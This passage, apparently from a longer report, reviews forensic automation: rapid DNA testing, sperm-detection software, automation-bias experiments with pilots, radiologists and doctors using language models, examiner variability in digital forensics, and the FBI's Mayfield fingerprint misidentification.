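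The manufacturer no longer makes this model, and newer devices may do better. The device and the laboratory also each tested only half of each swab. Even so, the researchers recommended analysing traces with a more sensitive method as well.

When the DNA database led to an identification, investigations using the rapid device took 22 days on average, compared with 192 in a group of earlier cases that followed the usual procedure. Much of this difference had little to do with the device. Police and prosecutors gave the rapid cases priority, and laboratory analysis accounted for only 19 of the 192 days. Most of the rest passed before the police sent off the samples or after they received the results. The laboratory has also become faster, and the Netherlands Forensic Institute's *NFI annual report* (2024) says that its automated line can deliver DNA results within three days. This makes it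 harder to justify risking the only sample on a rapid test.

The field experiment counted missed profiles and identifications but not missed exculpatory traces. Udo and colleagues describe no field study measuring how often investigators lose exculpatory traces when they use rapid tests or AI at a scene.

### What investigators do with fast results

Mapes's doctoral thesis, *Rapid DNA Technologies at the Crime Scene* (2017), describes an experiment in which 40 Dutch investigators each searched a house where actors had staged a violent robbery. The actors had left 31 traces connected with the crime, and the researchers had planted 15 unrelated ones. Half the investigators could hand samples to a mobile laboratory, which returned prepared results in about half an hour.

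Investigators with access to the rapid test collected 22 types of DNA trace on average, and those without it collected 25, a difference small enough to be chance. The largest difference was for a bloodstained dishcloth, which nine of the 20 investigators without the test collected but only one of the 20 with it. With so many traces to compare, this difference may also be a coincidence. Leaving the dishcloth did no harm here because the blood was the victim's and had nothing to do with the robbery, but the investigators couldn't have known that. Mapes told the participants that the test would not destroy samples, so her results don't show how they would have treated a sample they could test only once.

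De Gruijter, de Poot and Elffers used the experiment to study how investigators reconstructed the crime, and report in *Reconstructing with trace information* (2017) that fast results led to more accurate reconstructions. Udo and colleagues, however, describe the difference in the number of correct elements as small and not statistically significant. The technology didn't change investigators' tendency to look for confirmation, and they mostly used a result if it fitted what they already expected. They concentrated on finding the offender's traces rather than working out what had happened.

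A computer-based experiment with 48 English investigators produced a larger effect. de Gruijter, Nee and de Poot, in *Rapid identification information and its influence on the perceived clues*, showed them a house where two burglars had strangled a woman. She and her husband had argued that morning about her affair, and the witness statements pointed to him. Half the investigators also received results from twelve traces, six of which came from the burglars. Without these results, 17 of 21 investigators blamed the innocent husband. With them, 8 of 19 did. (These figures leave out the few who reached some other conclusion or none.)

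This is good evidence that a fast result can protect an innocent suspect, but the benefit depended on the researchers' choice of culprit. They point out that the same results would have misled investigators if the husband had been guilty, because the burglars' traces, such as a cigarette end outside the house, weren't strongly connected with the killing. The results also changed how investigators interpreted other clues. Those without the results tended to take the lack of damage as a sign that the husband had staged a burglary. A few others thought the killer had knocked on the door.

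Both groups could then choose up to six more traces for analysis. The group without the results chose 5.8 on average, and the group with them chose 3.9. In *Cognitive challenges at the crime scene*, de Gruijter and de Poot (2019) warn that early results may lead investigators to collect too little for a full reconstruction. This comparison is weak support for that warning, though it may be right, because the group with the results already had them for twelve of the most promising traces.

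The 21 investigators who had to choose every trace themselves had a more serious problem. Only four selected the scarf and only one selected the shoulder bag, although both were possible murder weapons and carried a burglar's DNA. The group with results often recognised such items as important because the researchers had already tested them. A real device can't help in this way unless somebody first swabs the right object.

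Investigators may also give too much weight to a trace that identifies someone. In *Identification at the crime scene*, de Gruijter, Nee and de Poot (2017) found that investigators considered traces with a database match more important than similar traces without one. The case involved two burglars, only one of whom was in the database. If the police later charged the wrong man as the second burglar, the unmatched profile could clear him. Dutch investigators didn't show the same preference. In *The use of rapid identification information at the crime scene*, de Gruijter and de Poot (2019) warn that concentrating on immediate leads can make investigators settle on an answer too early.

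The results also had more influence when they arrived after investigators had written down a first scenario. Nearly all of these investigators switched to the burglary. Udo and colleagues suggest that they could test their own idea against the results, while those who received everything at once struggled to combine the information. Asking investigators to write down a scenario before they see any results would be a simple precaution.

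### When to risk the sample

Mapes and colleagues propose that investigators decide whether to use the device by giving a value to each possible outcome. In one of their examples, a fast profile is worth 100 points and a laboratory profile 10, while a failure costs 50 points on the device and 5 in the laboratory. If *p* is the chance of a profile on the device and *q* the chance in the laboratory, the expected values are:

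- Device: 100*p* − 50(1 − *p*)
- Laboratory: 10*q* − 5(1 − *q*)

For the balaclava, *q* is 90%, so using the laboratory is worth 8.5 points, and the device does better whenever *p* is above 39%. The balaclava's *p* is 85%, so it should go into the device. Suppose instead that a fast profile is worth only 50 points and a failure on the device loses 500, with the laboratory values unchanged. Then *p* would have to exceed about 92% for the device to do better, so the balaclava should go to the laboratory.

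In a test of the method, New York investigators decided whether to use the device in written cases. Without any help, their decisions followed no clear pattern. Those who received success rates took them into account, and those who also used the decision method considered time pressure as well. This made their decisions more consistent, and the success rates are useful in themselves because investigators tended to overestimate their chances with poor samples. The test doesn't show that the decisions were better, since that depends on the points.

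The points can also leave out the interests of a future defendant. All four outcomes concern whether the police obtain a profile, and none distinguishes a profile that identifies the offender from one that clears a suspect. Investigators can allow for this by setting a very high penalty for a failed rapid test. But they set the penalty before anyone knows who the defendant will be, often when catching the offender quickly seems most urgent.

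### Searching microscope slides for sperm cells

In sexual assault cases, laboratory staff may have to search a microscope slide for a few sperm cells among thousands of other cells. Software can scan images of the slide and mark likely sperm cells for a person to check.

Fertility clinics have a similar problem when surgeons search testicular tissue for rare sperm, and the software that helps them has the same trade-off as the threat detector. *Fast and Accurate Sperm Detection Algorithm for Micro-TESE in NOA Patients*, a 2025 study, used conventional image processing rather than deep learning. The program found 58% of the sperm and wrongly flagged 5% of the other objects. The researchers estimated from a published graph that an older method found 87% but wrongly flagged 30%. They preferred fewer false alarms because an embryologist has to inspect every flag.

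A deep-learning system described in *AI-Based Augmented Reality Microscope for Real-Time Sperm Detection and Tracking in Micro-TESE* (2026) reflects the same preference. Its developers tuned it so that at least 80% of its flags were correct, and they acknowledge that it needs to find more of the sperm. This tuning suits a clinic that wants to save staff time, but it could be the wrong choice in a criminal case, where a slide may contain only one relevant cell.

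Suppose a forensic slide holds 2,000 other cells and the two error rates from the 2025 study apply to it:

| Share of sperm found | False alarms | Chance of missing a single sperm cell | Chance of missing all three, if there are three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | 100 | 42% | 7% |
| 87% | 600 | 13% | 0.2% |

The last column assumes that the program misses each cell independently. On a badly stained slide, it may well miss all three for the same reason. The rates may not carry over either, because the 2025 program's test used mouse tissue.

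*Testing the generalizability and effectiveness of deep learning models among clinics* (2024) tested a trained detector on ten samples in each of three clinics and found no significant change in precision or recall. This is some evidence that software can be moved between laboratories, but with so few samples the study could have missed a moderate drop. It also used semen samples, which are easier to search than a swab containing mostly the victim's cells.

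The harm from a miss depends on what the laboratory does with slides the software marks as negative. If staff examine all of them, the software saves little time. If they examine only the flagged slides, a sample with another man's sperm on it may never go for DNA analysis. Osborne, in *Why Forensic Science Needs to Protect Human Intelligence*, warns that human oversight can become symbolic when a scientist approves an output without understanding when the tool fails. Even an examiner who carefully confirms every flagged cell could be approving results without understanding when the software misses cells.

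Unlike a rapid DNA test, scanning leaves the slide intact, so a later examiner can still find a missed sperm cell if the laboratory has kept the slide. Staff could re-examine a random sample of the negative slides, as lawyers do with rejected documents. Scanning some slides known to contain a single sperm cell would let them measure recall directly in the hardest cases. Neither check would reveal blood, semen without sperm, or anything else the software was not designed to find.

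## Experiments on how people use automated advice

A laboratory may decide that its staff will examine only flagged slides, but people who work with automated aids can also stop looking without deciding to. Psychologists have studied this since the 1990s, mostly with students, pilots and doctors. They typically give participants an aid that is usually right, then arrange for it to be wrong or to fail to give a needed warning.

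### Button presses in a simulated cockpit

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people doing the same monitoring task with and without an automated aid. Eighty American students each flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes, using a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and four gauges. They had to press the correct button when the aircraft passed a marker on the map or a gauge entered its red zone.

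Half the students had a computer aid that announced these events and told them which button to press. The researchers told these students that the aid could make mistakes but that the map and gauges were always right. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events, and for another six it gave an instruction that the map or gauges contradicted.

Skitka writes in *Automation*, her report to NASA on the project, that students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. Pressing any button, even the wrong one, counted as noticing. Students with the aid also followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions on average (65%), and almost a quarter of them followed all six.

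The aid still improved the students' total scores. Those who had it responded correctly to about 89 of 100 events, compared with 84 for the others, because it helped them on the 88 events where it was right. A total score, however, counts every event equally. That is reasonable for gauges in a simulator, but in a criminal case, finding a few more incriminating messages doesn't make up for missing an alibi.

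Professional pilots make the same kind of error. Aviation Today (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the alert system falsely reported an engine fire. Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down, although the researchers had reminded them of five other indicators they could check. Afterwards the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

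### Cancers without a mark

Breast screening is closer to a search for evidence, because the reader looks through many images for something that is usually absent. Older screening software, called computer-aided detection, marks suspicious areas of a mammogram. In 2004, Eugenio Alberdi and colleagues published a test in which 20 experienced readers viewed 60 sets of mammograms with the software's marks, and another 19 readers viewed the same sets without them. Half of the sets showed cancer, and the researchers had chosen the cases so that the software was wrong about half of the cancers.

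Readers with the software found fewer cancers on average than readers without it, and the difference was greatest for cancers the software had failed to mark correctly. The two groups took part in separate studies, and the software was wrong far more often than it would be in a clinic, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, the result suggests readers took the absence of a mark as evidence that an area was healthy.

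Dratsch and colleagues tested a different kind of advice in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They told 27 radiologists that an AI system would suggest a BI-RADS category, which is a standard rating of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The researchers had in fact written the suggestions themselves. For the first ten mammograms every suggestion was correct, to build trust. For the next 40, 12 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, gives the results by experience:

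| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even very experienced radiologists got more than half of the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The gap between the columns overstates the harm, because correct suggestions probably raised accuracy in the left column. If inexperienced radiologists working alone would have rated, say, 55% of the mammograms correctly, the wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by about 35 percentage points rather than 60.

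### Doctors and language models

Language models give advice in fluent prose, which may make it more persuasive than a mark or a number. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers this plausible but found no study that had tested it directly. Recent trials do show that doctors can follow a language model's incorrect advice.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Consulting ChatGPT-4o's recommendations was optional. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those whose recommendations had no errors,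 a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, they lowered scores in those cases by about 28 points.

Both groups in the trial had advice, so it doesn't show whether bad advice was worse than none. A study of 223 health professionals did include a baseline. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, correct AI support greatly increased their chance of a correct decision, while incorrect support reduced their accuracy significantly below the baseline.

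A second trial tested a remedy. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 trained doctors six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with serious errors in three. Half the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT was on a benchmark, along with an accuracy score and a traffic light for each recommendation. The score was the average of ratings from three language models. Doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher, although the 95% confidence interval was wide, from 1.4 to 13.9.

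It's unclear whether the cues made the doctors more vigilant. A red light meant that other models' results cast doubt on the recommendation, so it gave the doctors new information as well as a reminder to check.

### Why people stop checking

People who follow a computer's wrong instruction may not have looked at the evidence against it, or may have seen it and trusted the computer more. Skitka tried to separate these explanations by asking 70 students to imagine flying a plane with a damaged engine. The computer told them to turn off one engine, but the gauges indicated that the other was damaged. Each student made 18 choices, knowing each time how reliable the computer and the gauges were.

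On average the students showed no preference for the computer. They usually chose the more reliable source, and when the two were equally reliable they split about evenly. Skitka concluded that the students in the simulator had followed wrong instructions because they hadn't checked the gauges. This explanation fits the simulator well, because checking meant looking away from a moving target. It fits the mammography experiment less well, because Dratsch's radiologists had to look at the image to rate it. They may have looked less carefully than usual, or seen the same features and interpreted them differently. A press release from the North American radiology society (RSNA, 2023) reported that Dratsch's team planned to use eye tracking to study how radiologists decide.

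A run of correct outputs is another plausible cause of overreliance. Dratsch and colleagues deliberately gave every radiologist such a run, so their results can't show how much difference it made. The simulator study gives some reason to doubt that people must overestimate a machine before they rely on it too much. Students with the aid thought it announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%, yet they still missed many of the events it didn't announce.

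Students who believed that the aid failed more often tended to make fewer errors. (Skitka's text describes this relationship backwards, but her table of correlations is clear.) Following wrong instructions correlated more strongly with feeling that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task (0.66, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Students reported this feeling only after the flights, so some may have been explaining their behaviour to themselves.

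Skitka then tested whether a second person would help by comparing 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. Both members of a pair had to watch for events, but only one pressed the buttons. Pairs made no fewer errors of either kind. Sharing a task can make each person feel less responsible for it, which would explain the result, but the second student may instead have been busy with the multiplication problems they also had to solve.

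Time pressure probably makes overreliance worse, since people are most tempted to use an aid when they have too much to do. These experiments provide little evidence of how much worse, because the researchers didn't compare short time limits with long ones. In the simulator, students with the aid didn't follow the target any better than those without it, which they should have done if they were relying on the aid to free attention for the joystick. They also found the work just as difficult and reported trying just as hard, so at least some of their vigilance was lost without any benefit to them.

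### Rare targets

People miss things more often when those things are rare, even without software. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searched cluttered pictures for tools, much as airport staff search X-rays of bags for weapons. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one picture in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

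Two changes in behaviour can produce this effect. Someone who has found nothing in the last 50 pictures stops searching the next one sooner, and also needs a clearer view of an object before deciding that it is a tool. Both changes save time and avoid false alarms. When tools are rare, they hardly affect the total number of correct answers, but the few errors they cause are mostly misses.

On the phone with 100,000 messages, the five alibi messages make up one in 20,000. The detector also concentrates the incriminating messages, which make up 8% of the flagged messages but only about one in 10,000 of the rest. If the detective samples the unflagged messages, she will read for hours before she reaches one that matters.

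This weakens the sampling check, in which she had to read about 44,600 unflagged messages for a 95% chance of coming across at least one of the five alibi messages. If she overlooks 30% of those she comes across, as the volunteers did with the rarest tools, her chance of missing all five rises from 5% to about 15%. (The 30% is only illustrative, because reading a message is different from scanning a picture, and a message about milk is easier to overlook than a hammer.)

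Airports deal with the problem partly by inserting images of fake weapons among real bags, which makes targets less rare and shows which screeners miss them. Police could do something similar with a training copy of a phone. They would have to plant both threats and messages that help the suspect, or officers would get better at finding only one kind.

### What 53 examiners found in the same file

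Software errors are easier to judge if we know how much people miss without automated flags. Nina Sunde, a researcher at the Norwegian Police University College, and the cognitive scientist Itiel Dror measured this in a 2021 study of 53 digital forensic examiners from eight countries. Each examined the same 3-gigabyte file for signs that somebody had leaked confidential information. According to The Justice Gap's *Digital forensic evidence relied upon in court*, the examiners had four to five hours to analyse the file and write a report.

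Sunde and Dror had selected 11 traces in the file, such as emails, documents and chats. Some took more work to find than others, but none was complex. Nobody found all 11. Forensic Magazine's *Study Suggests Digital Forensic Experts are Prone to Bias* reports that 26% of the examiners found one to four, 66% found five to eight, and 8% found eight to ten (the last two ranges overlap in the magazine's report). The examiners' average recall was therefore between 38% and 65%.

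Even specialists with a small file and half a working day missed traces, so it is wrong to argue against search software by assuming that a careful human would have found everything. Their results can't be fairly compared with the 90% recall in the invented example, because the kinds of trace differ and examiners can recognise things that a threat detector was not designed to find.

Sunde and Dror also gave the examiners different information about the case. Scottish Legal News' *Study reveals worrying biases of forensics experts* reports that some heard that the suspect had confessed, some that she had a strong motive, and some that the police thought somebody had framed her, while a control group received only the basic scenario. Examiners who thought she might be innocent found the fewest traces, and those who heard about the motive found the most. The confession made little difference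 compared with the control group. This may be because a confession makes further searching seem unnecessary, while a suspect with a motive still has to be proved guilty.

Contextual bias affected the examiners' search itself. Their expectations influenced how much they found, even though no program had flagged anything. Many said they had kept an open mind by considering alternative hypotheses. In Forensic Focus' *Researcher Nina Sunde on Reducing Bias in Digital Forensic Analysis*, Sunde says most had done this only in their heads, and suggests that just thinking about alternatives doesn't prevent bias.

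The usual remedy is to withhold context from examiners, and Forensic Magazine reports that Sunde and Dror recommended giving them only what is relevant to their task. In the interview, Sunde is more hesitant about how to do this. It's hard to say in advance what is irrelevant when searching a computer, and she compares starting with too little information to walking into a library. The computer also contains context, since an examiner who reads a suspect's emails will soon form an opinion of the suspect.

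Examiners who received identical information also differed widely in what they found. On the researchers' measure of agreement, where 0.8 or more is strong and anything below 0.667 is inadequate, the group that agreed most scored 0.51. A single examiner may therefore miss traces that a second would find. If two examiners each found a random half of the traces, they would together find about three quarters. They would have to search separately, since Skitka's pairs, who watched the same screen, did no better than people working alone.

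### When people ignore good advice

Not every study finds overreliance. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, examined whether doctors copied a chatbot's assessments. The researchers trained a program to distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who didn't, and it did little better than chance. They also found no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. They call this compelling evidence against direct copying. It is good evidence that copying wasn't widespread, but the researchers hadn't planted errors in the chatbot's advice, so a few doctors could have followed bad suggestions without changing the overall pattern.

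Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. They found no automation bias in their sense of the term, since participants followed an algorithm's prediction about as often as the same prediction from a human expert. In the second experiment, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about an ethnic group, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. The civil servants didn't show this pattern, but they took part soon after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm, which may have made them careful.

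These results are compatible with those from the simulator, since people can rely too much on advice without caring whether it came from a machine. Selective acceptance may be the bigger danger in an investigation, because a detective who accepts flags against her main suspect but dismisses flags against the suspect's brother will seem to be exercising independent judgment.

Doctors sometimes rely too little on automated advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 American doctors. Those with access to a language model scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without access. The doctors with access would probably have done better if they had followed the model more often, at least on these written cases.

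In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues analysed 106 experiments and found that people and machines working together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat both when people alone were better than the machine, perhaps because they could tell when to ignore it. The students in Skitka's experiment scored 89% with an aid that was right on 88% of events, so they added very little to it.

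A detective could recognise evidence that a threat detector wasn't built to find, but to do so she has to read messages it didn't flag.

### Training, explanations and deciding first

Telling people to check an automated aid seems to do little. In Skitka's second simulator study, students who were told they could check the aid's instructions followed, on average, 3.8 of six wrong ones. Those told they must check followed 3.3, and those also taught about the two kinds of error and how to avoid them followed 2.6. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction made no difference.

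None of these measures significantly reduced the number of unannounced events that students missed. This is the more worrying result for evidence searches, because a person can check a wrong instruction when it appears but can catch an unannounced event only by watching everything all the time.

Explanations of an AI's output don't consistently reduce automation bias. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, explanations can occasionally increase trust in wrong answers.

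The evidence on accountability is mixed. In a 2000 study, Skitka and colleagues found that students made fewer errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found no significant effect when they made pilots of highly automated aircraft accountable. Pilots who felt accountable regardless checked more and made fewer errors, but they may already have been more careful.

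Deciding before seeing an AI's output can protect people from bad advice, but it can also lead them to reject good advice. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with help from AI. Those who had to record their own answer first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. By contrast, nearly all the English investigators who wrote down a scenario before seeing rapid DNA results changed their minds. The results gave them specific new facts to test their scenario against, which may be easier to accept than a second opinion alone.

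For a phone search, the detective could write down what would clear the suspect, and where she would look for it, before she opens the list of flags, so that the flags can't influence her plan. The plan also turns the alternative hypothesis into a written task, as Sunde recommends, and a defence lawyer can later check whether anyone carried it out.

### From cockpits to detectives

The percentages in these experiments don't carry over to police work. Skitka's students had seconds to respond and nothing at stake, while detectives may have weeks and someone's liberty depends on their work. Dratsch's radiologists received wrong suggestions for 30% of the later mammograms, an error rate that would soon discredit a real product. Most randomised trials with language models use written cases, as *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026)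 points out, so the doctors, unlike detectives, don't have to decide what to ask or look for next.

Detectives are probably in a worse position than the students in some respects. The students could check a gauge at a glance, but the detective would need almost 275 hours to read every unflagged message. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to check. Detectives also get poorer feedback. A radiologist may learn about a missed cancer when the patient returns with symptoms, but an alibi message that nobody opened may never be found.

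Detectives have one advantage because defence lawyers have every reason to look for errors and can sometimes search the same data. Many detectives also know the case well enough to see when a flag makes no sense. Experiments with ranked fingerprint lists and face-match scores are closer to detectives' work, but they test how people compare candidates rather than whether they keep looking through messages.

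Automation bias is also hard to recognise in a real investigation. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that proving it often requires knowing what the correct decision would have been. Skitka's experiment met that requirement because the researchers knew which gauges were in the red zone, but nobody knows how many alibi messages an ordinary seized phone contains.

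Researchers could get around this by planting alibi messages on a test phone and giving it to two groups of detectives, only one of which sees the software's flags. Both groups would need the same time and freedom to search. If 20% of detectives would find the alibi without flags and 5% with them, the researchers would need about 75 detectives in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Finding that many may be hard. Sunde persuaded 65 examiners to take part in her study, of whom 53 finished, and she describes recruiting them as really demanding.

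## Fingerprint searches: the Mayfield error and the effect of ranked lists

An automated fingerprint search returns a list of people whose prints resemble the one from the crime scene, and an examiner then decides whether any of them left that print. In 2004 this process led the FBI to wrongly link an Oregon lawyer to the Madrid train bombings.

### From a mark to a list of names

A fingermark is the impression a finger leaves by accident, for instance on a window. A print is the much clearer copy that police take when they arrest someone. To compare them, examiners rely mainly on minutiae, the points where a ridge of skin ends or splits.

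In 2004 the FBI used IAFIS, a system that held the prints of more than 47 million people. An examiner looked at the mark on a screen and recorded the position and direction of some of its minutiae. The program compared this pattern with the stored prints, scored each by how well the points corresponded, and returned the 10 or 20 with the highest scores. The examiner then compared these candidates with the mark by eye, and a second examiner had to verify any identification.

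The program used less information than a person would. According to the US Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, the program ignored the path of the ridges between points, pores, and other tiny details. It also did not distinguish ridge endings from splits.

*Integrating AI Systems in Criminal Justice* (2025) describes how neural networks can now find the minutiae. They also handle distorted marks better. But a conventional search still ends with a ranked list and a human decision, so the main danger in the Mayfield case remains with newer software.

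### Why a bigger database contains better lookalikes

A close non-match is a print from the wrong person that closely resembles the mark. Suppose that one finger in 100 million resembles a particular mark closely enough to fool a good examiner. (This figure is invented, and the table assumes that fingers are independent.)

| Prints compared with the mark | Chance of at least one deceptive lookalike |
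|---|---|
| 10 (one suspect's fingers) | 1 in 10 million |
| 1 million | 1% |
| 10 million | 10% |
| 100 million | 63% |
| 470 million (the size of IAFIS) | 99% |

These chances are the same whether or not the person who left the mark is in the database. If he is, his print will probably be on the list too, and the examiner may notice that it fits better than the lookalike. The examiner can't make that comparison if his print isn't in the database.

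A resemblance that would be very strong evidence against an existing suspect is therefore much weaker if it comes from a search of millions. Ken Smith, a fingerprint examiner who spent 14 years on a board that investigated complaints of wrong identifications, told the Inspector General that he had seen 25 to 30 of them. All but one involved candidates from computer searches. This fits the arithmetic, but it's hard to know how much it proves without knowing how many correct identifications came from searches.

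### The mark on the blue bag

Train bombings in Madrid killed about 200 people on 11 March 2004. Spanish police searched a stolen van near one of the stations and found a plastic bag of detonators with a usable fingermark on it. They sent the FBI a digital image of the mark. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006) gives the fullest account of what happened next.

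Terry Green, an FBI examiner, recorded seven minutiae and searched three databases. He found no match among the candidates from the civil and terrorism files, but the fourth of 20 candidates from the criminal file looked like a match to him. That candidate was Brandon Mayfield, whose prints were on file because police had arrested him as a teenager over a car burglary. Green didn't yet know his name. Once he had decided on a match, he stopped comparing the other candidates, which was normal practice in the laboratory.

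John Massey, a retired examiner working on contract, verified the identification on 19 March. Michael Wieners, the head of their unit, agreed without doing a complete examination himself. He was uneasy about the upper left part of the mark, which matched nothing in Mayfield's prints, but accepted Green's explanation that it came from a separate touch. Two other colleagues who looked at the prints informally also noticed differences. Neither had time to finish, and only one thought he might have mentioned his concerns to Green.

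The FBI put Mayfield under 24-hour surveillance and secretly searched his home and office. According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Chronology of Events Related to the Mayfield Case*, agents found nothing that linked him to the bombing, and his passport had expired. One agent remarked that if he was guilty, he was "one cool customer". Agents still believed he had touched the bag, and speculated that he might have travelled under a false name, or touched it in America before somebody took it to Spain.

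On 13 April the Spanish police reported that their own comparison was negative. Two days later, before finding out why, the FBI laboratory told agents that it was "absolutely confident" in the match. Wieners then flew to Madrid with enlarged images. The Spanish examiners had found eight similarities, but also differences they couldn't explain, including in the upper left part of the print. Wieners had an explanation for each difference and left expecting the examiners to change their minds. The Spanish examiners said they had agreed only to look again.

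In early May, journalists began asking about an American suspect. The FBI feared that Mayfield would flee and arrested him on 6 May as a material witness, which allowed it to hold him without charging him. Kenneth Moses, an independent expert Mayfield's lawyers had chosen, testified on 19 May that the mark came from Mayfield's left index finger.

The same day, the FBI learned that the Spanish police had identified the mark as the right middle finger of Ouhnane Daoud, an Algerian. The police had found documents with his name in the ruins of a flat where suspects had blown themselves up, and they had his prints on file because of an immigration violation. His finger accounted for the upper left part of the mark as well. The court released Mayfield on 20 May, after 14 days in custody, and the FBI later apologised. On 24 May the FBI withdrew its identification of Mayfield by declaring that the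 mark could not be used to identify anyone. The following month, it identified the mark as Daoud's.

### What the search did and what the examiners did

The search worked as intended and found the stored prints most like the mark. Without it, nobody would have had reason to compare an Oregon lawyer's fingerprint with a mark from Madrid. The resemblance was real. Green charted 15 points shared by the mark and Mayfield's print, and other examiners later used ten of these to identify Daoud. Daoud's prints came from Spanish files and were apparently not in the FBI's, so the search could return only similar prints from other people.

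The examiners added the other five points themselves. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Assessment of the Causes of the Fingerprint Misidentification* concluded that Green had begun to see details in the blurred mark because they were visible in Mayfield's clear print. Daoud's finger had no corresponding details.

The best evidence for this is the seven minutiae Green recorded for the computer search before he saw Mayfield's print. He later changed the type or position of five of them, making them fit Mayfield's print better, although four of those five had been correct originally.

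The examiners also relied on details too small for such a poor mark. Wieners found one pair of tiny dots very persuasive, but the dots appeared in only one of several copies of Mayfield's prints. The laboratory had a rule that a single unexplained difference ruled out an identification, but in practice it did little to stop the examiners, because they could always suggest an explanation, such as a second touch or distortion. Each explanation might have been plausible on its own, but they were unlikely to all be true.

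Experts disagree about whether the examiners trusted the computer too much. An international panel of fingerprint specialists convened by the FBI thought the power of the IAFIS match had led Green to expect the prints to match. The Inspector General rejected this, because Mayfield was only fourth on the list and Green had searched at least seven other Spanish marks without identifying anyone. These facts are good evidence that Green didn't simply defer to the ranking, but they don't rule out a milder effect, in which appearing anywhere on the list makes a candidate seem more plausible.

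The later examiners faced a different influence because they knew that a respected colleague had already found a match. Wieners admitted that this had biased him. Massey refused to be interviewed, and the Inspector General found too little evidence to conclude that the verification procedure had swayed him, partly because Moses, an outsider, had reached the same conclusion. Moses's agreement makes pressure within the laboratory a less likely explanation, but he also knew the FBI's answer before he started, so it doesn't show what he would have concluded without that knowledge.

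Mayfield was a Muslim and had represented a convicted terrorist in a child custody case. The laboratory didn't know this when it made the identification, but the Inspector General concluded that learning it later probably contributed to the examiners' failure to reconsider after the Spanish police raised doubts. This is an example of contextual bias. Wieners conceded that the examiners might have been more sceptical about someone with a less suspicious background.

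### Moving the match down the list

Because Mayfield was fourth on the list, his case is little evidence of the effect of being first. Itiel Dror, who also worked on the study of 53 digital examiners, tested that effect with colleagues in 2012. They gave 23 fingerprint examiners 160 candidate lists each as part of their normal casework. Each list had 15 candidates, for a total of 55,200 comparisons. The researchers changed the position of the matching print so that it no longer reflected the computer's score.

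*Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025) summarizes evidence that fingerprint examiners spent more time on whichever print was at the top of the list and were more likely to call it a match, whether or not it was one. They sometimes wrongly identified a print near the top even when the right print was further down the same list. When the matching print was lower down, they were also more likely to exclude it or call the comparison inconclusive.

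Examiners probably learn this habit from experience. If the right print is usually near the top, it makes sense to look hardest there. The habit does most harm when the program has ranked the right print low. This is more likely with poor marks, which also need the most careful comparison.

### Two error rates

Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches*, measured how often examiners are wrong about candidates from the FBI's current database, which is larger than IAFIS and better at finding lookalikes. They gave each of 156 examiners 100 pairs of a mark and a print. The mark and print came from the same finger in 20 pairs and from different people in 80, but the examiners didn't know these proportions.

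| Examiner's decision | Same finger | Different people |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | 62.6% | 0.2% (wrong) |
| Exclusion | 4.2% (wrong) | 69.8% |
| Inconclusive | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| Mark has no value for comparison | 15.8% | 17.2% |

The rate of wrong exclusions was about 20 times the rate of wrong identifications. The response counts in To and Cuellar (2026), in *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025*, imply about 120 wrong exclusions and about 20 wrong identifications, although there were four times as many chances to make a wrong identification.

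One participant made most of the wrong identifications, and no two examiners made the same one, so a second examiner would probably have caught them. By contrast, other examiners reproduced 15% of the wrong exclusions. In 2004 the FBI required a second examiner to check identifications, which is understandable because an identification can put someone in prison, but this rule did nothing to catch misses.

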